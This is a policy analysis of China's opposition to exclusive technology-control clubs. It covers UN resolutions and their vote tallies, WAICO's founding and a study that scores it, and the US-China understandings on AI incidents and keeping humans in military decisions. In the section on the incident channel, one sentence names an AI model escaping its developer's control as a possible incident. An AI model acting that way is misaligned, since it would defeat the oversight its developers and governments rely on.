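The UN General Assembly's 2024 text added the Initiative's phrase about coercive measures and accused unnamed states of trying to impose such measures through existing control groups. But China dropped the 2022 text's demand that these groups admit everyone, and it qualified an absolute ban on restrictions by adding the word "undue". None of the three texts mentions AI or chips.

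The first vote was close. In the First Committee in November 2021, 55 states, including the United States, opposed the draft, Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record, so China won with the support of about two fifths of the members.

By November 2024, China's proposal had majority support in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The committee's report records 102 votes in favour, 53 against and 25 abstentions. Every member of the G7 and the EU voted against it, as did Australia, South Korea, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Argentina. China and its 34 co-sponsors, who included Russia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Ethiopia, had gained votes from countries that had previously abstained or not voted. The opposition was as large as in the Assembly's 2021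 vote, although committee and Assembly votes are not strictly comparable.

The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about coercive measures, and kept it by only 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on that paragraph but voted for the full resolution. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the full resolution. A fair number of governments evidently wanted freer trade in technology without endorsing an accusation against the United States.

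The individual votes look more awkward for Washington now than they did at the time. All five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 had voted for China's resolution, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand also voted to keep the paragraph on coercive measures. Six of the seven founders of Pax Silica voted against the resolution, but Singapore voted for it. Kazakhstan voted for all of it and had co-sponsored the 2021 draft, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). Governments see no contradiction between joining an American supply-chain group and voting for a Chinese resolution.

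Western governments have argued that the resolutions could undermine older agreements against the spread of weapons. China answers in its working paper that the resolutions have the same aims, and that a debate among all UN members would make those agreements more legitimate. China's 2024 revisions somewhat support this, since they dropped its demand that every country be let in.

The resolutions have had little practical effect. The Secretary-General published the report in 2022, and China says governments listed many examples of undue restrictions in it. Talks have continued, but the Assembly's recommendations could not stop the United States from widening its chip controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

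According to Yicai (2026), a Shanghai business news service, the committee approved a fourth version on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, and the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the text urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time, less than three weeks after BIS issued the data-centre rule. Xinhua quoted Guo Jiakun, who mentioned AI in the first part of his answer and condemned attempts to build a technological "iron curtain". He said the resolution had passed by a large majority but gave no figures.

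### China inside the older control clubs

China belongs to one club that restricts trade in dangerous technology and has tried to join another. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear materials and equipment. The same year it applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits its members' exports of missiles and drones. The members did not admit China, partly because the United States doubted that Chinese companies had stopped selling missile parts.

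China applied to both groups, so it does not object to every exclusive group. It has even helped keep India, a large developing country, out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. Since India applied in 2016, China has resisted its entry on the ground that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, China's partner, has not signed it either. China kept building reactors in Pakistan after joining the group in 2004 and argued that an earlier agreement allowed it, which Washington disputed. As a member, China could block a rival and interpret the rules in its own favour.

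In its working paper, China explained why it considers the older groups acceptable. It cited the nuclear and missile groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement on weapons and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials. China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group, but it approved of the promise by Wassenaar's members not to direct their controls against any state. It contrasted all four with CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Communist bloc during the Cold War, and accused "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild it.

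So China can accept a club that controls a dangerous item, but it rejects one that targets a particular country, above all China itself. Critics could reply that a rule against arming a particular state is sometimes justified, and that China has voted for Security Council sanctions on North Korea and Iran. But those sanctions came from the Council, where China could have vetoed any text it opposed.

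### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the closest thing to a universal export-control law. It forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against non-state actors acquiring these weapons, guard the relevant materials and run effective export controls. These duties bind every UN member because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

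China voted for the resolution, as did every other member of the Security Council. The five permanent members had negotiated the text for months before the ten elected members received it, and many governments outside the Council complained that fifteen countries were legislating for the rest. China's present objection to rules written by a few countries would have fit this case well. China took part anyway, probably because it had helped write the text and because the resolution targeted terrorists.

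China also obtained changes. The United States had wanted the text to mention intercepting suspicious shipments, which could have meant boarding foreign vessels at sea. At China's insistence, the Council asked instead for "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law. Each government also decides how to write its own laws, and a Council committee collects reports but cannot punish anyone.

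### China's own controls on minerals

China produces most of the world's rare earths, gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first big American chip controls, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths. Reuters has described these near-monopolies as China's retaliatory weapon in the tariff war.

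China went much further in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. China suspended the measure a month later, in the same truce in which the United States suspended its change to the blacklists.

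China presents its export controls as ordinary national security measures that don't target anyone, and the United States says much the same about its chip controls. This similarity weakens any claim that China opposes export controls, or their reach into third countries, on principle. It also explains why the peaceful-uses resolutions use the word "undue", which lets China argue that its own restrictions are justified. Japan or the United States could test China's position by proposing an amendment against coercive limits on critical minerals. China would find it awkward to vote against the amendment, even though accepting it would be against its interests.

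### Asking the UN to endorse the coalition

If the United States and its partners asked the General Assembly to endorse their chip controls, China would vote against the resolution. This is the safest of the forecasts about club-made texts. The resolution's purpose would be to restrict access to technology, so no amendment could make it acceptable to China. China would have had no part in writing it, and developing countries would get nothing from it. In the Security Council, China would veto it.

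If the coalition's text went to a vote and governments divided as they did in 2024, its sponsors would have about 53 votes and their opponents about 102. The United States has launched Pax Silica since the 2024 vote, but a member such as Singapore or Kazakhstan might well abstain. China would probably welcome a vote on the text because it would put on record how few governments support the controls.

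Washington also has its own reason not to seek a universal rule. It now issues, refuses and suspends licences as its relations with Beijing change, and a universal rule would make that harder. A weaker request, such as a paragraph that took note of Pax Silica, would probably fail too. At Paris in 2025, China accepted a passing mention of the G7's work, but the G7 code, unlike Pax Silica, was not an attempt to reduce the world's dependence on China. China could support a paragraph in favour of secure supply chains that named no group, because it has its own complaints about disruption.

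### A rule about non-state actors

A rule on the model of Resolution 1540 would have a much better chance. Its main paragraph might read as follows, in wording invented for illustration:

> *Calls upon* all States to adopt and enforce laws that prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from supplying non-State actors with AI systems or services that would materially help them to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure.

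This would apply to American and Chinese suppliers alike and leave each country to implement it through its own laws. China has already made much of the case for it. In its working paper, it described stopping terrorists from obtaining weapons technology as a task for all countries, and in 2025 its deputy foreign minister wanted the Security Council to organise a response to terrorists who misuse AI. The export controls it drafted in October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

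In the Assembly, China would most likely join once the text was amended. It would ask for a sentence on the right to peaceful uses, which it could copy from its own resolutions, and for help with enforcement in poorer countries. It would refuse any right to stop ships or inspect laboratories. If the sponsors agreed to these terms early, it might co-sponsor the text.

"Non-state actor" would need a careful definition, because every private AI developer is one in the ordinary sense. Resolution 1540 limits the term to people and organisations that act without a state's lawful authority. The same limit here would exclude licensed Chinese companies. Otherwise, American officials could treat a sale of chips to such a company as a breach, and China would see this as the old controls renamed.

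Open-weight models pose the biggest difficulty, because a developer that publishes its weights supplies everybody, including terrorists. Nuclear material doesn't raise this problem, because it can't be downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot's cuts to its abilities, so a strict reading of the paragraph might have forbidden its release. China would probably insist that the rule cover only those who knowingly supply terrorists, or that developers comply if they test a model and remove its most dangerous abilities before release. American officials might call either condition a loophole for Chinese companies.

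A binding version would have to go through the Security Council. The 2004 precedent, Resolution 1540, is less reassuring than it looks because the Council adopted it less than three years after the September 11 attacks, when Washington and Beijing were cooperating against terrorism and neither saw the other's software companies as a threat. China could again use its veto power to change the wording, as it did to remove interdiction from that resolution. It would probably vote for a narrow text on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. On hacking, it would be more likely to abstain or to send the question back to the General Assembly, where a recommendation would leave Chinese developers more freedom.

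## The smaller groups China leads or joins

China complains about small circles but also works in small groups itself, which makes its complaints less convincing. Since July 2025 it has founded an AI organisation that covers about a fifth of the UN's members and issued AI declarations with two sets of partners. It has also reached bilateral understandings on AI safety with the United States.

Beijing does not seem to object to small groups as such, since it takes part in these. Nor does it seem to object to every group that leaves China out, since it works with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which have both written AI texts without it.

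### WAICO from proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, at the conference where China also published its Action Plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Venezuela, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

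Eight more governments signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that most of them sent their ambassador in China, so joining was probably not difficult. The total had reached 38 by mid-August. No G7 country appears to have joined.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called all 38 countries founding members and invited others to join, Xinhua reported. He also spoke of getting the organisation up and running, so it was evidently not fully working yet. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Many of the other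 signatories may still have to ratify it, so the 38 may include governments that intend to belong but have not yet joined.

### What the agreement is known to contain

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states. The members will deal only with civilian AI, as Elgeldina reported from Kazakhstan in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

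China does not seem to have publicised the full text. State media printed the legislature's one-sentence ratification decision without the agreement. But Kazakhstan's AI ministry posted a draft on a government website. Elgeldina reported that the public could comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, so comments had almost no time to change anything.

The official summaries do not cover how WAICO's members vote, who pays, or whether existing members must approve new ones. These rules will matter more than the list of purposes. If WAICO decides by consensus, any member can block a standard it dislikes, but if it decides by majority, China will need allies. If most of the money comes from China, smaller members may defer to it whatever the voting rule. If existing members can reject applicants, they can close WAICO to new members whenever they choose.

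China has promised a good deal of help in its own name. In Shanghai, Xi offered AI cooperation centres to the African Union, ASEAN, the Arab League and several other groups, China Economic Review reported, along with the training places and weather-warning system. It is not clear what WAICO itself will be able to offer.

### Fifteen bodies on one scale

Much of the commentary on WAICO concerns China's motives. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure where the organisation stands among the others. They chose fifteen international AI texts and bodies and gave each a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly its public documents emphasise each of seven principles. Five of the seven marks go into a single score:

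orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a body puts more weight on sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it puts more on rights and safety. The researchers also scored breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body any state can join. They scored machinery out of five, giving a body a point for each of these it had: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own budget, rules for voting and a clear list of members. These are seven of the fifteen results.

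| Text or body | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide on AI | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |

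Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because they see no existing organisation that is open to every state, sets no test of political values and puts development first. They considered the International Telecommunication Union as a counterexample but set it aside as a technical agency that doesn't make general rules for AI. That is reasonable, but WAICO's main known functions are also technical.

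WAICO and the G7 process are 3.5 points apart. One disputed mark cannot explain that gap, because a single mark can move a score by at most one point. But zero on this scale is not neutral, because three principles count as positive and only two as negative. A balanced text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, and so would look closer to China's side than it is.

Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose AI governance institute helped found China's AI safety association. The fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. Their affiliations are a reason to check the marks, and they released their data so that others can. They did not test whether a second reader would give the same marks.

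Timing is a bigger problem. The draft is from June 2026, before the agreement existed, and the researchers coded WAICO from its founding statement, whereas several of the other texts had been negotiated. A government announcing a new body can easily promise openness. WAICO gets full marks for breadth because China said any state could join, while the G7's Hiroshima process gets 0.30. Yet Japan's Friends Group for that process has 66 countries and regions, many more than WAICO. However, the Friends Group's members had no say in writing the G7 code, whereas WAICO's members presumably get a say in its decisions.

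The study makes three predictions that readers can now begin to check. The authors expected WAICO's members to come mainly from developing countries, and they have. They also expected few members to belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group founded on shared democratic values, but at least Brazil belongs to both.

Their third prediction was that WAICO would set no political condition for entry, and none is known. But the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) lists respect for sovereignty and for "the diversity of civilizations" among WAICO's principles. Beijing often uses such phrases to answer foreign criticism of its political system. These are also values, though most governments can accept them without changing what they do.

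### A rival club outside the UN?

According to China Economic Review's summary of a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, China wanted to use WAICO to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Critics of China's position can add that WAICO resembles the exclusive clubs Beijing opposes, because a minority of states wrote the agreement and will harmonise standards among themselves. A country that joins now has to accept a text that others have settled, which was one of China's objections to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

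Chinese officials answer that WAICO is open to every country and supplements the UN. The chair's statement from Shanghai supports the UN's central role and its two new AI bodies, and promises that WAICO "shall be open to all countries". In November the state newspaper Economic Daily wrote that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it, and presented China's quick ratification as a response. The complaint about under-representation is fair, but founding another organisation is an odd way to reduce fragmentation.

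The critics are right on the legal point, because WAICO is independent and no UN body created or supervises it. China could have asked the General Assembly to set it up, as the Assembly did with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. All 193 members, including the United States, would then have negotiated its powers. China chose willing partners instead, and got a signed treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai within a year.

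There is less evidence that WAICO is a rival to the UN. It has not taken over any UN work, and Guterres is unlikely to have attended the signing if he had thought it a threat. Rivalry could come later, for example if WAICO's members agreed on standards that conflicted with the ITU's, or brought a finished position to the Global Dialogue and refused to change it.

The evidence that WAICO is exclusive is weaker still. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later without any known objection from Beijing. American officials, by contrast, drafted a letter telling governments to choose. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar explains that the country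 needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

At present, though, Beijing gives up little by keeping WAICO open, because the organization has almost nothing to withhold from outsiders. An application from Japan or the United States would test that openness much better than Kazakhstan's did.

WAICO is structured more like the G7 process with its Friends Group than like Pax Silica. A few governments settle a founding text and then invite everyone else. Fu Cong objected at the UN to a few countries imposing their rules on others, and WAICO has not done this, since it has no rules yet. China will be in an awkward position when the members agree on a standard and want the UN to adopt it. China would then be asking 155 other states to accept the work of 38, which is close to what it would refuse from the G7.

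If Japan wanted the Assembly to take note of the G7 code, it could offer to mention WAICO in the same sentence. China would find it hard to accept the mention of WAICO while objecting to the mention of the code, though the United States might object to both.

WAICO could also affect UN votes without producing any rules. Guey and colleagues think it will most likely become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger meetings. Thirty-eight votes would have been more than half of what Russia needed to win the committee vote on its AI draft in November 2026. But Brazil, Georgia, Iran and Vietnam have very different foreign policies, and no known part of the agreement obliges them to vote together.

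### Two groups that choose their members

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group in which China and Russia are the largest powers, fits the definition of a club better than WAICO does. A country can join only if all existing members agree. At Tianjin in September 2025, SCO leaders promised to coordinate "governance rules, and technical standards" for AI, so they also intend to make rules among themselves.

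China does not seem embarrassed by this, partly because the SCO leaders also supported the UN's central role in decisions on AI and welcomed China's 2024 General Assembly resolution. They promised little that could restrict anyone and described their cooperation on investment and uses of AI as voluntary. The English version in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine countries as its authors and omits India, the SCO's tenth member, so even this group did not speak for all its members.

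The leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro two months earlier. Guey and colleagues gave the statement the same orientation score as WAICO but classified it as the work of a club. China accepts closed membership when it belongs to the group and likes what the group's text says.

China also accepts some groups it does not belong to. Beijing has not called the African Union's AI strategy or ASEAN's guide the work of a small circle, and Xi offered both organisations a cooperation centre. Neither group is trying to hold China back, and neither has asked China to follow its rules. China complains when a group that leaves it out also restricts its technology or expects others to adopt rules that China had no part in writing.

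Japan's sponsorship of the G7 code could meet the second condition. The safety institutes' network would meet it only if its members asked others to adopt their methods. Pax Silica comes closest to meeting the first condition.

### If Beijing limited access to its best models

China's offer to developing countries depends heavily on models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cites the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The article gives 418 million downloads for Google's Gemma models in 2026 and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems can fetch the same model repeatedly, but the gap is very large.

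Even so, Beijing has been weighing curbs on foreign access to China's best models since at least July 2026, though it does not seem to have announced a general limit. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference would allow such a limit. It encourages open source "in a responsible manner" and respects companies' choices, so a Chinese developer could keep its next model closed without breaking any promise made there.

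If the limit applied to every foreign user of the most dangerous models, China could defend it as an ordinary security measure, as it defends its mineral controls. WAICO's members would be disappointed, since one of the organisation's aims is to widen access to AI.

China could instead exempt WAICO's members. That would give governments a strong reason to join and turn WAICO into a group whose members get technology that others can't have. China could then hardly accuse Pax Silica of dividing the world. Beijing has shown no sign of planning such an exemption, but granting one would be the clearest evidence that its objection to exclusive groups depends on who runs them.

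### The understandings with Washington

China's smallest forum for discussing AI is its bilateral talks with the United States. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on communications in a military crisis. The White House added that the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

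Neither government appears to have explained in public what counts as an incident. It might be a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack carried out by AI agents, or a drone that fires at the wrong target. Different ministries would handle these, each with its own secrets to protect. A channel also does not oblige either government to notify the other of an incident. Either could decline to use it, and Beijing has sometimes left American calls unanswered during military crises.

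Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A financial news site is weak evidence of a diplomatic agreement, but Trump gave a similar account. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported the next day that he said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. The two presidents seem to have agreed that guardrails should exist, but not yet on what they should be.

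The most specific claim, about military AI, comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

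Xi's reported words were more general. He wanted China and the United States to coordinate on the dangers of AI and keep people in charge of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

If Bessent is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is much vaguer. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike or by approving a whole campaign in advance, and each government would decide for itself which actions are "major". Neither has described a way to check the other's compliance.

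The two governments reached all this during a dispute over technology. The US Commerce Department had issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. In the same interview, Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China is evidently willing to discuss safety with a government that is restricting its technology, as long as the talks don't require it to accept the restrictions.

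In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same in 2025. Opposing global rules is consistent with making a deal with Xi, because in a bilateral negotiation Trump gets something in return from the only other country with comparable AI, and he can walk away. The United States has only one vote in the General Assembly and can lose there, as it did that month over Russia's draft.

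### Taking a two-power text to the UN

Suppose that the two governments wrote down what Bessent described and brought it to the General Assembly. The main paragraph might read as follows, in wording invented for illustration:

> *Affirms* that human beings should take part in every decision to begin a major military operation, and that States should not leave such decisions to artificial intelligence.

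The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, presenting identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other countries won firmer promises on peaceful uses of nuclear energy and on disarmament, and the General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Beijing, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, denounced the treaty as a fraud by the two superpowers and joined only in 1992.

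The Security Council can move faster. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Council adopted a resolution endorsing the plan less than two weeks later. China voted for a text that two other countries had largely settled, though it could have vetoed the resolution.

This time China would have helped write the text, and developing countries could quote its own words about "a handful of countries" back at it. Beijing's best answer would be that the rule applies first to the two governments that wrote it, because they have the most advanced military AI. It could add that the Assembly was free to change the wording. Fu Cong began to make this argument in 2024, when he approvingly reported the Lima understanding to the Security Council. No Chinese official is known to have applied it to the Shenzhen understanding, so this answer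 is an inference.

China would probably co-sponsor the paragraph, because it would have helped write the text, which restricts nobody's access to technology and leaves each government to apply it. The paragraph is weakest on the fifth question, since developing countries would have had no voice in the first draft and would get no practical help. China would therefore want some of them as co-sponsors from the start.

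The two powers would also lose control of the text once negotiations began. Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and would try to add a call for one. Others would try to add conditions on nuclear arsenals, and every nuclear-armed state withheld its support from the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. If such amendments looked likely to pass, both powers might prefer to keep their understanding out of the United Nations.

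Trump could support the paragraph without contradicting himself, because a promise about how armies make decisions does not regulate AI companies. The "minimum guardrails" would be harder for him to support. If they covered how developers test or release their models, a universal version would be the kind of global rule he rejects, and Washington would be more likely than Beijing to block it.

China could then table the text alone. The United States would have to vote against words its president had accepted, or explain why they meant something different in the Assembly. American officials can avoid this problem by not putting the understanding in writing, which may be one reason so little of it is public.

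The incident channel would be easier to extend, at least in a modest form. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. Members could ask each government to name a contact for AI incidents too. China would probably join consensus on this, and might co-sponsor if the text included training for countries without specialists. Both China and the United States would resist any duty to hand over technical details of their own companies' models.

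Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, AsiaOne reported. The G20 took up the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and it could similarly widen support for a US-China text before anyone brought it to the UN. But the United States is hosting this year and can keep the subject off the agenda.
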